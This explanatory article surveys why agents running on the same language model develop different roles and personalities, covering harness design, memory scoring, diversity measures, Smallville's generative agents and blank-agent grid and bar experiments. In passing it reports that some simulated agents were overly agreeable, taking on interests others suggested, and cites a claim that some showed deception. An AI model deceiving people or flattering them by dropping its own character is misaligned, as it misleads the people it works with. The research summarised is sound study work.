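# Role and Personality Differences Among AI Agents Built on the Same Model

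## How one model can run many different agents

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training that don't change in ordinary use. An agent is one running instance of such a model, with its own instructions and memory and any tools its designers connect to it. One model can run many agents at the same time, and since 2023 researchers and companies have put groups of them into simulated towns, computer games, small shops and software teams for hours, days or months. The agents in these groups often come to do different jobs, associate with different agents and write in different ways, even though they all share the same weights.

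Some writers expect copies of one AI system to act as a unit. Simulations of this kind provide some of the few observations of copies with separate histories.

### Fixed weights, different prompts

In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary program code that assembles the model's input text (the prompt), calls the model, and carries out what comes back. They describe the model as a memory-less function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p, returns an answer a, and retains nothing from the exchange. For an agent to act on what happened yesterday, the harness has to include that information in today's prompt. Models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, but *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) points out that this kind of learning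 doesn't change the model's weights either. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that no dedicated part of the system holds the agent's identity. Each call rebuilds it from text, which competes with task instructions and everything else in the prompt.

Differences between agents running on the same model must therefore come from the prompt, or from chance while the model is producing its answer. The most obvious source is the persona prompt, a written description of who the agent is, which the harness repeats at every step. Another is accumulated memory, a record of what the agent has done and heard, parts of which the harness feeds back later. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a world of fifty agents whose persona prompts never changed while each agent wrote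 its own memory, so the same persona could end up with very different memories. Persona and memory can also overlap, as in *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), where agents could rewrite the files that describe who they are, and the harness put the revised files into the next session. Prompts also differ with an agent's location, since an agent at the mill gets a description of the mill, and with the messages that happen to reach it.

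Chance affects each token (a word or a piece of one) that a model produces. The model returns a probability for every candidate, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely candidates; at zero, it always picks the most likely one. Even then, reruns may not be identical. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, and *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) traces unpredictable outputs, under fixed random seeds, to these rounding errors. A tiny change is enough to alter the output in some regions of input, but in others the output stays the same to the last bit. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran groups of three agents at temperature zero and still got conversations that differed from run to run. They point to the agents' names, which varied between runs. Different names in the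 prompt can lead otherwise identical models to respond differently, and the conversation can then preserve or enlarge the difference.

A few projects go further and give each agent some weights of its own, so the agents no longer run on quite the same model. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) attaches an adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, to each of 100 agents. The adapters start out similar and diverge as the agents' life histories lengthen.

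### The agent cycle

Harnesses vary, but most run each agent through some version of the same cycle. The harness first collects new observations, such as the agent's surroundings and any messages. It then uses a scoring rule to retrieve the few memories relevant to the current situation, since the full record would overflow the prompt or crowd out what matters. It combines the persona prompt, memories and observations into one text, and the model returns a continuation naming an action or a line of speech, which serves as the agent's decision. The harness carries out that decision, for example by moving the agent across the map or sending its message. Finally, the harness stores an account of what happened, and the cycle starts over.

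Two agents in an invented village run on the same model, with the same prompt ("You live in this village; help it prosper"), the same starting place and empty memories. The only difference is the message each receives one morning. The miller asks one agent to help carry grain, and a shepherd tells the other that the sheep have got out. The model now receives a slightly different prompt for each agent and produces a different action. One agent's memory gains the line "I carried grain for the miller", and the other's gains "I brought the sheep in". On the next turn, the agents are in different places, with different neighbours in earshot.

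Suppose a stranger now asks both agents what they do. The harness retrieves a memory about grain for one and a memory about sheep for the other, so the first would probably answer with something like "I help out at the mill". That answer enters both its own memory and the stranger's, and the next villager who needs flour hears where to go. After a few days, one agent's record reads like a miller's and the other's like a shepherd's, and the model continues each record accordingly. A single message was enough to start this process, in which each output becomes part of a later input. If the whole village's memories were erased and the two agents were returned to where they began, there would be no difference between them.

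Two agents may diverge early and still not end up very far from each other. Jaca and Török (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tracked the text and internal states of models from nearly identical starting points and found that the paths diverged in sudden jumps but stayed within bounds. Kong and colleagues found the bounds rather tight. In fifteen conversations of 1,000 rounds each, with no topic prescribed, the text of the last 500 rounds differed in meaning from that of the first ten by an average of only 0.19, on a measure where 0 means no difference. The models kept using new words but introduced few new ideas. Agents built on the same model also start with a common character because they share weights. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the helpful assistant as a privileged persona in models that have gone through the later stages of training.

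### What "personality" refers to

People who write about such agents use the word "personality" for at least four things. The first is role, the function an agent performs in its group, such as farming, chairing meetings or checking the others' code. The second is manner of speech, which can differ between agents with the same role, as when one farmer is curt and another chatty. The third is how an agent answers a personality test, usually a questionnaire on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The fourth is the values an agent shows in its choices when something is at stake, for instance whether it keeps a promise that is no longer in its interest.

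The gap between models' answers on personality tests and their choices is well documented. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' stable self-reported traits did not consistently predict their behaviour in later tasks. This could be a problem with the questionnaires, because broad traits predict particular acts only weakly in people too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility with eleven models and four tasks, including a card game about risk and a test of yielding to social pressure. Only three of 88 combinations of model, task and Big Five trait gave a statistically significant correlation, and only one of those was in the direction theory predicts. Questions about a specific intention predicted behaviour much better when the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, with an average correlation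 of 0.40 on three of the tasks, which is about the human level. When they were in separate conversations, the answers no longer predicted yielding to social pressure. Persona prompts made test answers more consistent across conversations but did not make behaviour match those answers.

The gap between what models report about themselves and how they behave does not seem to come only from describing them in human trait words. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used traits derived from models' own behaviour and still found the gap for every trait except verbosity. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned the test statements themselves into scenarios and found that the answers still predicted conduct poorly. These studies mostly compare models or prompt settings rather than agents with long memories,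 so they do not prove that such an agent's test answers are uninformative. They are reason enough not to treat a shift in test scores alone as a shift in conduct.

Any of these differences can be seeded, meaning it is assigned before the run, or emergent, meaning it arises during the run among agents that began with the same description or none. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses seeded differences. All its agents run on one model, and each receives a profile before the discussion begins, with a personality such as "Skeptical", a field of expertise, and a core belief such as "Precision outweighs speed". If the sceptical agent then raises doubts, the model has followed its instructions, which reveals little about the effects of interaction. To study emergent differences, Liu (2026), in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, designed a society where every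 agent starts with the same internal state, an empty memory and the same one-line description of itself. Many worlds combine both kinds. Alisch and colleagues took their fifty personas from an existing collection, but nobody told the agents whom to talk to, and they formed lasting pairs on their own. Even agents with the same description seldom start exactly alike, since they usually need different names and often stand in different spots on the map.

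### Measuring difference

Shannon entropy puts a number on how varied the roles in a group are:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of agents in a given role, and the sum runs over all roles. In a village of ten where everyone farms, the only share is 1, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and H is 0 bits. If five farm and five stand guard, both shares are 0.5, log₂ 0.5 is −1, and H = −(0.5 × −1 + 0.5 × −1) = 1 bit. Nine farmers and one guard give about 0.47 bits. Ten agents in ten different roles give about 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten agents.

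*Project Sid* (2024), a series of simulations in Minecraft, calculated the entropy of agents' jobs. The result depends on how jobs are categorized. Splitting "farmer" into "wheat farmer" and "beet farmer" can raise the entropy even if the agents do the same things. *Interaction Theater* (2026) applies the same formula to the words in a single agent's comments instead of to jobs. This measures the variety of that agent's vocabulary and doesn't show how much agents differ from each other.

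Researchers can use the silhouette score to measure how much agents differ in the style and subject of their writing. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content lie close together. For each text, a is the average distance to the other texts by the same agent, and b is the average distance to the texts of the nearest other agent. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.6. A score of 0 means that the text is equally close, on average, to its own agent's other texts and to those of the nearest other agent.

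Masumori and colleagues computed this score for six agents that ran for about twelve weeks. The score for the agents' unprompted writing rose from near zero in early April 2026 to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above its starting level. The score for their messages in a shared chat stayed near zero throughout. Masumori and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the agents had diverged in their concerns and behaviour, but explicitly not as a sign of stable personality. The six agents also ran on four different models, which is another reason for caution. Differences between the models would presumably have shown from the first week, so the agents' histories probably contributed to the rise, but the designers also changed the system several times during the run.

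Persistence measures whether a difference between agents lasts, which entropy cannot show. Suppose ten villagers draw lots each morning, and five farm while five stand guard. Entropy is 1 bit every day, yet no agent has a lasting role. A simple persistence score is the share of agents who keep their job from one day to the next. Drawing lots yields 0.5 on average, so in this village a score of 0.5 means no persistence. A village where everyone always farms scores 1 but has no differentiation, so the two measures need to be read together. Liu's protocol uses a similar pair of measures for internal states. The distance between agents should grow over the run, while the distance between an agent and its own earlier state should start large and shrink as habits settle.

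All of these measures pick up noise. If one agent answers the same questionnaire twice at a temperature above zero, its answers will differ somewhat. Two agents with no history will differ from each other for the same reason, so a difference between agents is meaningful only to the extent that it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of a single agent.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how conversation affects the personality scores of cloned agents. Each group had eight clones that started from identical states, except for a private brief that leaned one of two ways on a budget question. Some groups talked in pairs for thirty rounds, and others did not talk. All the clones answered an unrelated ten-item Big Five questionnaire at the start and end. Summed over the five traits, scores moved 0.92 points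 more in the talking groups than in the silent ones in one scenario and 0.91 more in the other, or a little under a fifth of a point per trait. In the first scenario, all eight talking groups moved further than any of the five silent ones. The differences were smaller, at 0.49 and 0.65, when the talking groups were compared with clones that had neither a brief nor a conversation.

A shift like this doesn't necessarily make agents differ from one another, since a whole group can move in the same direction. Most of the shift also occurred without a conversation partner. When Zheng and colleagues had other clones write to themselves for thirty rounds, their answers moved 0.69 and 0.71 points more than those of the silent groups. That is about three quarters of the effect of conversation, and the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance with so few runs. Text accumulating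 in an agent's history seems to cause much of the shift, whoever wrote it.

Interaction also changes what counts as a sample. When eight clones talk to each other, they influence one another's answers, and Zheng and colleagues argue that the group then counts as one observation instead of eight. By this reasoning, a town of fifty agents is a single data point, however many messages it generates. For that reason, Alisch and colleagues ran their world ten times from the same start. A friendship that forms in one run may be an accident, so they needed repeated runs to check whether the same two agents became friends more often than expected by chance.

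## Smallville: twenty-five agents with written personalities

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) ran twenty-five agents in a small simulated town called Smallville for two days of game time. All of the agents used gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT, because the stronger GPT-4 was still invitation-only. *Emergence World* (2026), which describes a later platform of the same type, credits Smallville with pioneering the approach. The designers wrote each agent's job, character and family ties in advance, so the town is mainly useful for seeing what two days of memory added to these descriptions.

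### The town and its residents

Smallville looks like the computer game The Sims. It has houses, a college with a dormitory, shops, a park, a bar and a cafe. Agents walk around, use objects and talk to each other in ordinary English when they meet. They know only the places they have seen, and their knowledge of a place can go out of date after they leave.

Each agent began with a one-paragraph biography. John Lin's biography describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people. He lives with his wife Mei, a professor, and their son Eddy, who studies music theory. He thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man, likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom Moreno, and knows of two other neighbours he hasn't met. The harness split the biography into phrases and stored each phrase as a memory, so John's biography and later experiences were in the same record.

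Many prompts also included a short summary of the agent. The designers wrote the agent's name, age and traits (Eddy's traits were "friendly, outgoing, hospitable"). The model wrote the rest at regular intervals from retrieved memories about the agent's character, occupation and feelings about recent progress. Part of the summary could therefore change as the agent's memories accumulated.

### Memory, reflection and planning

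Park and colleagues call the record of an agent's experiences the memory stream. Each entry has a text, the time of its creation and the time of its last retrieval. Entries can be as minor as "The refrigerator is empty". The harness scores each one against the current situation and puts the highest-scoring ones into the prompt:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the memory is stored. Cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance is the similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the current situation. The harness rescales each score so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In Smallville, all three weights (α) were 1.

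Suppose Isabella Rodriguez, who owns Hobbs Cafe, has only three memories when her friend Maria Lopez asks about a party. The values below are invented, and the rescaled values are in brackets.

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting out the pastries | 1 | 0.995 (1) | 2 (0) | 0.30 (0.17) | 1.17 |
| Planning the party with Maria | 24 | 0.887 (0) | 7 (1) | 0.80 (1) | 2.00 |
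| The refrigerator is empty | 10 | 0.951 (0.59) | 3 (0.2) | 0.20 (0) | 0.79 |

The conversation with Maria comes first even though it is the oldest. If the prompt had room for only two memories, it would leave out the one about the refrigerator. Retrieval also resets a memory's recency, so a memory an agent has just used becomes more likely to come up again. This could help an early difference between two agents last.

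Reflection added more general statements to the stream. It ran whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The harness gave the model the agent's 100 latest memories and prompted it to write three questions that those memories could answer. The harness then retrieved memories for each question, and the model drew conclusions from them, citing the memories it had used. One conclusion was that Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, was dedicated to his research on gentrification. Later reflections could build on such conclusions.

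Reflection could change whom an agent preferred. When a user asked Klaus to choose someone to spend an hour with, the version without reflections chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he met often but only in passing. The version with reflections chose Maria, because she and Klaus both cared about research.

Planning keeps an agent's behaviour coherent over a day. If the harness asked the model only what Klaus should do at a given moment, the model would have him eat lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at 1 pm. The harness therefore had the model outline each day in five to eight blocks, then divide these into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Agents could still abandon a plan in response to events, for example to start a conversation.

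### What the judges compared

To test these components, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents at the end of the two days about their identity, memories, plans, reactions to surprises and opinions of others. One hundred people each watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked five answers to each of five questions by how believable they were. Four answers came from versions of the agent with different parts of its memory available, and a crowdworker wrote the fifth as the agent.

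Park and colleagues converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a system for rating game players. The full architecture scored 29.89, the version without reflection scored 26.88, and the version without reflection or planning scored 25.64. The crowdworkers scored 22.95, and agents with no access to the memory stream scored 21.21. All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the last two. The crowdworkers were not expert writers, so they provided only a basic human comparison.

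These scores measure how believable the agents' answers were, and twenty-five agents could all give believable answers and still be much alike. The ablations applied only to the interviews. Park and colleagues ran the town once with the full architecture and then restricted what each version could retrieve, because separate runs would have diverged and been hard to compare. The results show that memory improves an agent's answers, but they don't show how the town would have developed without it.

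### What two days added

At the start of the run, only Isabella knew that she intended to host a Valentine's Day party, and only Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor. By the end, eight agents knew about the candidacy and twelve about the party. For every agent that claimed to know, Park and colleagues found the source conversation in its memory, so none of the claims was made up. Some later papers give thirteen for the party, perhaps because they count Isabella in addition to the twelve who heard about it.

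Five of the twelve invited agents came to the party. Of the seven who didn't, three mentioned other commitments. One of them, Rajiv Patel, was busy with an upcoming show, which fits his biography as a painter. The other four expressed interest in the party but had made no plan to attend, so their absence looks more like a failure of planning than a difference in character.

The agents also got to know each other. Park and colleagues asked each agent about every other agent and counted a pair as connected if both knew of each other. Network density, the share of possible pairs that were connected, rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs to about 222. Only six of the 453 answers were invented. But knowing of someone is a weak kind of relationship, and a rise in density doesn't necessarily make agents more different, since at a density of 1 every agent would know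 everyone in town.

The designers seeded the agents' jobs, homes, families and traits, as well as Isabella's party plan, Sam's candidacy and Maria's crush on Klaus. Nobody scripted Maria's invitation to Klaus, but it follows closely from what the designers wrote. It also matches what a model would have learned about Valentine's Day from its training data. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that in open-ended simulations generally, it can be hard to tell whether a social pattern emerged from interaction or the model retrieved it from what it already knew.

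The acquaintances and shared plans are more plausibly emergent. Sam met Latoya Williams in the park, learned about her photography project, and asked about it when they met again. A few habits changed too. Many agents initially had lunch at the cafe, but some switched to the bar after learning about it. Park and colleagues count this as an error because they had intended the bar for later in the day. They don't describe any agent taking up a new occupation on its own.

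The agents' opinions of one another are harder to interpret. In one conversation Tom tells Isabella that he doesn't like Sam and finds him out of touch with the community. In another he tells John that Sam has been working hard and will get a lot of support. Park and colleagues quote both but don't trace Tom's opinion over time, so he may have changed his mind or may just be inconsistent. Van Duijn and colleagues write that some Smallville agents showed deception or stubbornness, but *Generative Agents* doesn't report either.

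### Politeness and borrowed interests

Park and colleagues noticed that the agents were too polite. Mei often greeted her husband formally, asked about his day, and ended by saying it had been good talking to him "as always". The agents were also too cooperative. Other residents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party, and she rarely said no, even though these ideas didn't match her character. Later, when asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

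The suspected cause is instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. This is plausible because all the agents shared the same tuned model despite their different biographies. But Park and colleagues did not test it by running the town on an untuned model. Later research on how agents return to the model's default character examines the question more directly.

The way the harness built an agent's summary may have contributed to the change in Isabella's interests. Once others had talked to her about literature, those conversations were in her memory stream, and the model could use them when describing her. In a similar case, Klaus was asked in his interview what inspired him most, and he mentioned local politics, medication development and mathematical patterns in nature. These are not obvious interests for a student of gentrification, but they resemble the concerns of other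 residents, including John the pharmacist. Park and colleagues discuss only Isabella's case as a change of interests. If the same thing happened to many agents, conversation made their interests more alike, though it also gave them different acquaintances.

Knowledge from the shared model's training could also override facts about the town. Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who wrote *Wealth of Nations*, which is by the eighteenth-century author of the same name.

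### One run, and the reruns that followed

Simulating two days in the town cost thousands of dollars and took several days. The run shows that news can spread through such a town without a script and that some agents will act on it. It can't show how many agents would usually hear about the party or whether the same friendships would form again, because the whole town is a single observation by the reasoning of Zheng and colleagues. Two days is also too short to tell a lasting habit from a passing one, and Park and colleagues call for longer observation.

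Later researchers repeated the party. *Affordable Generative Agents* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used gpt-3.5-turbo again, with a cheaper harness that reused old plans and compressed what agents remembered about each other. *Infected Smallville* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) switched to GPT-4.1-mini and ran the town three times under ordinary conditions.

| Study | Runs | Knew of the party | Knew of the candidacy | Came to the party |
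|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 1 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Yu and colleagues | several | 12–17 | 4–12 | not reported |
| Choi and colleagues | 3 | 12–13 | not reported | 6–8 |

The spread of news is therefore repeatable, but the original figure of eight means little by itself, given the threefold range for the candidacy. Neither study is an exact replication. Choi and colleagues changed how agents decide whether to start a conversation, because the model's answer to the original yes-or-no question was overly sensitive to small changes in wording. Such details may have partly determined how many conversations took place in the first Smallville, and so how far news spread.

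How many agents heard about the party probably also depended on the biographies, which determined who knew whom at the start. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reproduced the party with a simple statistical model fitted to decisions by DeepSeek, another language model. When each agent had about six acquaintances, an average of 11.4 agents heard about the party and 4.5 attended. About 7 heard when each agent had four acquaintances, and about 19 when each had ten. When every informed agent could talk to everyone, the news reached all 25. The real Smallville network was not available, so the close match to the original party at six acquaintances is only suggestive.

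Choi and colleagues also tested what happens when every agent receives the same new memory. In three further runs, on the night before the party, the agents read a newspaper article about a swine flu outbreak. Most of the usual number of agents still knew about the party, but only one or two came to the cafe at party time, and Isabella postponed the party in two of the runs. An article about type 2 diabetes, which isn't infectious, had no such effect, and seven guests came. One shared article thus changed the behavior of agents with quite different biographies in the same direction.

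Yu and colleagues came closest to testing how much variety the agents could produce. They ran a three-agent version of the town repeatedly and counted new kinds of activity, which stopped appearing after many runs. The agents' behaviour closely matched their written profiles, and random sampling mostly changed the wording. Adding randomly chosen memories to the prompt produced a wider range of activities. In one case, the memory "toilet is idle" led Isabella to plan to clean the toilet before her guests arrived. This suggests that new behaviour came more from new text in the prompt than from random sampling, though three agents in a small, fixed setting had little opportunity to do anything unexpected.

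All of these reruns kept the biographies, and none measured whether the agents' personalities had changed by the end. To separate the effects of a persona from those of memory, researchers have to give one agent's memories to another, as Alisch and colleagues later did in their fifty-agent world. Leaving out the biographies is another way to find out what interaction can produce.

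## Ten agents that started with no personality

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) ran ten agents with no biographies. The agents moved around an empty grid for 100 steps and sent messages to whoever was nearby. All ten ran on Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in July 2023. At the end they gave different answers to a personality test, and Takata and colleagues attribute the differences to the agents' interactions. It is hard to tell how much of the change would have happened without contact with other agents.

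### One grid and three prompts

The grid had 50 by 50 squares, and an agent that walked off one edge reappeared on the opposite side. At every step, the harness prompted the model three times for each agent. The first prompt was for a message to nearby agents. The second was for a summary of the agent's situation, which became its new memory. The third was for a move of one square in any of four directions, or a decision to stay put.

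Each prompt contained the agent's name, its coordinates and its own memory. The first two prompts also contained the messages it had received, but the movement prompt did not, so one agent could affect another's movements only through the second agent's memory. Messages reached agents up to five squares away horizontally and vertically, an 11-by-11 area covering just under 5% of the grid. An agent placed at random therefore had roughly a 36% chance of starting with another agent in range.

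All the agents started with empty memories, and their prompts differed only in name and coordinates. Random sampling at a temperature of 0.7 could add further differences. Position probably mattered more than name because it determined who heard whom, and a first message could start the kind of divergence described earlier for the miller and the shepherd.

### Habits, caves and hashtags

All the agents mostly moved up or right and rarely moved down or left. GPT-4 had a similar bias, and some directions remained more popular than others when Takata and colleagues renamed the directions as compass points. This bias looks like a default of the models rather than something the agents picked up from each other.

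The agents differed more in how often they stayed put. Agents 0, 1, 2 and 9 often did, while Agents 3 and 7 did not. Agents 5 and 8 began to do so only after they had come within range of others. Takata and colleagues conclude that agents stop more once they have been in a group. The causation could also run the other way, since an agent that stops is less likely to leave its group. But the researchers also varied the message range, with ten runs at each setting. At range 0, where agents could not receive each other's messages, they rarely stayed put. At ranges of 5 to 25 they often did, though less so when the range was very wide. The link between contact and staying put is the best-supported result in the paper, because it comes with repeated runs and a control without contact.

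The agents' memories also diverged, while messages within a group became similar. Takata and colleagues show this on a two-dimensional map of the texts' embeddings but don't quantify it. They suggest that messages converge because they are public, whereas memories are private. This can't fully explain the difference, because the memory prompt also contained the neighbours' messages. Each memory was partly a rewrite of the previous one, which may have preserved early differences. Masumori and colleagues later found a similar difference between long-lived agents' unprompted writing and their chat messages.

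The grid was empty, but the agents soon began to describe things in it. An earlier version of the paper, *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024), reprints the first such messages. At step 4, a message from Agent 2 mentioned a nearby cave system that could provide shelter. (The sender introduces itself in the message as Agent 4, so either the label is wrong or the model wrote as the wrong agent.) Agent 0 proposed a search for hidden treasure at step 10 and described trees that formed a map-like pattern at step 16. A hill was first mentioned at step 19. Mentions of the cave and the hill spread in one group of agents, while mentions of the treasure and the trees spread in another.

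Some agents may have come up with the same invention independently because they ran on the same model. Agent 9 also wrote often about a cave system, but Takata and colleagues report that it belonged to a group only in the first step, before the cave first came up.

Hashtags are easier to trace. Agent 0 used "#cooperation" and "#competition" in step 1, Agent 1 copied them, and Agent 8 adopted them when it joined the group, and they lasted until step 34. In the runs that varied message range, hashtags disappeared quickly when agents had no contact and survived longest when the range was short. Few new ones appeared when every agent heard every message.

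At step 1, Agent 0 had no specific goal, according to its memory. By the end of the run, at step 100, its memory described an alliance of ten agents looking for treasure, with votes and a rotating leadership. Agent 0 was to investigate the trees, and Agent 2 a small design near the centre of the field. There were no trees, and the agents could only walk, stand still and write, although the assignments read like a division of labour. The jobs that identical agents took up in *Project Sid* at least involved different actions in the game.

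### Nearly one personality type, then five

Takata and colleagues gave the agents the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a 93-question test. It places a person on one side or the other of four scales, and the resulting four letters give one of sixteen types. The researchers replaced the movement instruction in each agent's prompt with a test question and kept the agent's memory in the prompt.

At step 0, nine agents were INFJ and Agent 9 was INTJ. At step 100, there were four ISTJ, three ENTJ, and one each of ESFJ, ESTJ and ISFJ. The entropy formula introduced earlier gives the variety of types:

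Before: H = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

After: H = −(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 2.05 bits

The maximum for ten agents is 3.32 bits, so the group went from about 14% of the maximum to about 62%.

This overstates the change, because the agents' initial scores were close to 50% on three of the four scales. The test has about 23 questions per scale. If an agent gives 12 introverted answers and 11 extraverted ones, the test labels it an introvert, and changing a single answer makes it an extravert. If coin flips decided the letters on all three of these scales, ten agents would have an average entropy of about 2.4 bits, more than the 2.05 that Takata and colleagues observed. The real answers weren't random. Eight of the ten agents answered every question identically at the start, so the text that accumulated over 100 steps must have changed some answers,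 but small changes would have been enough to produce this many types.

Much of the change was also in the same direction:

| Scale | Step 0 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion (E) or introversion (I) | 0 E, 10 I | 5 E, 5 I |
| Sensing (S) or intuition (N) | 0 S, 10 N | 7 S, 3 N |
| Thinking (T) or feeling (F) | 1 T, 9 F | 8 T, 2 F |
| Judging (J) or perceiving (P) | 10 J, 0 P | 10 J, 0 P |

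Seven agents moved from N to S, and eight of the nine that started at F moved to T. The agents became less alike, as the average difference between two of them rose from 0.2 letters to 1.4. But they also moved in similar directions, and each ended up even further from its own starting type, by 2.1 letters on average. This was possibly because their memories had filled up with plans and procedures, which would favour practical and logical answers.

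Takata and colleagues suggest that the agents may have taken on roles as leaders and followers, because popular descriptions of the MBTI call ENTJ the commander and ISTJ the inspector. The agents' movements don't fit this well. Of the three ENTJ agents (3, 7 and 8), Agents 3 and 7 had apparently never been in a group, so they had no one to lead.

Contact also seems less important in the repeated runs. ENTJ was the most common type at every message range, including range 0, so agents often became ENTJ even when they never received a message. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found that clones writing only to themselves showed most of the shift in test scores seen in clones that talked to each other. More types did appear in the runs where agents could exchange messages, so contact had some effect, but Takata and colleagues report this from pie charts without a statistical test. The detailed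 before-and-after results come from a single run, which was somewhat unusual because its most common type was ISTJ.

The test is a weak instrument. For it, Takata and colleagues cite a 1995 article by Gregory Boyle about its psychometric limitations. They don't report testing any agent twice at the same step, which would have shown how much the answers vary by chance. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025) notes growing evidence that the personas language models express are unstable. Kocielnik and colleagues' results with the better-established Big Five are another reason not to infer an agent's behavior from its four-letter type. Takata and colleagues also tested the agents only at the start and end, so nobody knows whether an agent that tested as ISTJ at step 100 would have had the same result at step 90.

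### A crowded bar

The same team later used a stronger model, GPT-4o, and gave the agents something to compete for. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed twenty blank agents around a bar for 1,000 steps. The economist W. Brian Arthur described the El Farol problem in 1994, using a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant unless too many people come. In the simulation, the bar became uncomfortable when at least twelve agents were inside, and only those agents were told this directly. The prompt described the bar but set no task and mentioned no wish to go there.

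Most agents went anyway, and attendance settled slightly above the limit in all ten runs. Agents in the bar stayed 76.5% of the time when it was uncrowded and 42.4% when it was crowded. Agents outside stayed out 39.0% of the time when the bar was uncrowded and 81.2% when it was crowded. Agents that remained after the bar first became crowded had been inside significantly longer than those that left within 50 steps. Their history may have affected the decision, or they may already have been more inclined to stay.

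The clearest case of a role is Agent 18, which repeatedly left the crowded bar to make room for others and explained this in its messages. Nobody had assigned it this behaviour. The example comes from one run, and Takata and colleagues don't report how often such an agent appeared in the others. Leaving a crowded bar was also fairly common, so Agent 18 stood out for its consistency and the reason it gave. Some agents in the same run never entered the bar.

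What the agents wrote varied mostly with the situation. They sent invitations on the way to the bar, wrote about waiting when they were outside with a group, and expressed excitement once inside. The same agent wrote all three kinds of message at different times. The memories again differed more between agents than the messages did, so this pattern, at least, is not limited to Llama 2.

Takata and colleagues also replaced the word "bar" with "library", keeping the space, the communication rules and everything else the same. Agents tended to enter the library individually, whereas they had gathered in groups before entering the bar. The model's prior associations with bars and libraries must account for the difference. All the agents therefore shared much of the social behaviour seen in the bar from the start, although it took interaction to bring it out.

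Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, played a simpler version of the game with six models, some older than GPT-4o and some newer, in groups of three or four agents that could not communicate. They sorted 154 agents using a method set to produce three types: one that requested access in most rounds and usually met a crowd, one that requested it less often and succeeded more, and one that mostly stayed away. Most of the agents had persona prompts, which partly determined their type. For example, 58% of the agents with a risk-averse prompt were sorted into the type that mostly stayed away. Mori and Johnson did not run a group in which every agent was neutral, so their types can't show what blank agents would do.

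### Blank agents on stronger models

Other experiments have tested parts of the idea without the grid. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with ten times as many weights as the one on the grid, into a group chat about a project such as a food delivery app. The prompt gave each agent only a nickname and the names of the others. Two other models then labelled every message for behaviours such as leading, agreeing and making small talk. Over 21 runs, the average similarity between two agents' mix of behaviours was 0.85, where 1 means an identical mix. In groups made up of different models it was 0.56. The copies did behave differently from one another, but much less so than agents built on different models. The conversations were short and every agent read the same messages, so the agents had little chance to build up separate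 histories.

Liu's initially identical agents develop strong differences through a numerical simulation, not through the language model. The simulation gives each agent its own random sequence of needs and reinforces whichever state fits those needs, until one agent is, say, mostly impulsive and another mostly calm. DeepSeek-Chat then receives each agent's profile and speaks for it, so the language model starts with seeded differences. Agents with distinct profiles described themselves in more varied ways than agents whose profiles had stayed alike.

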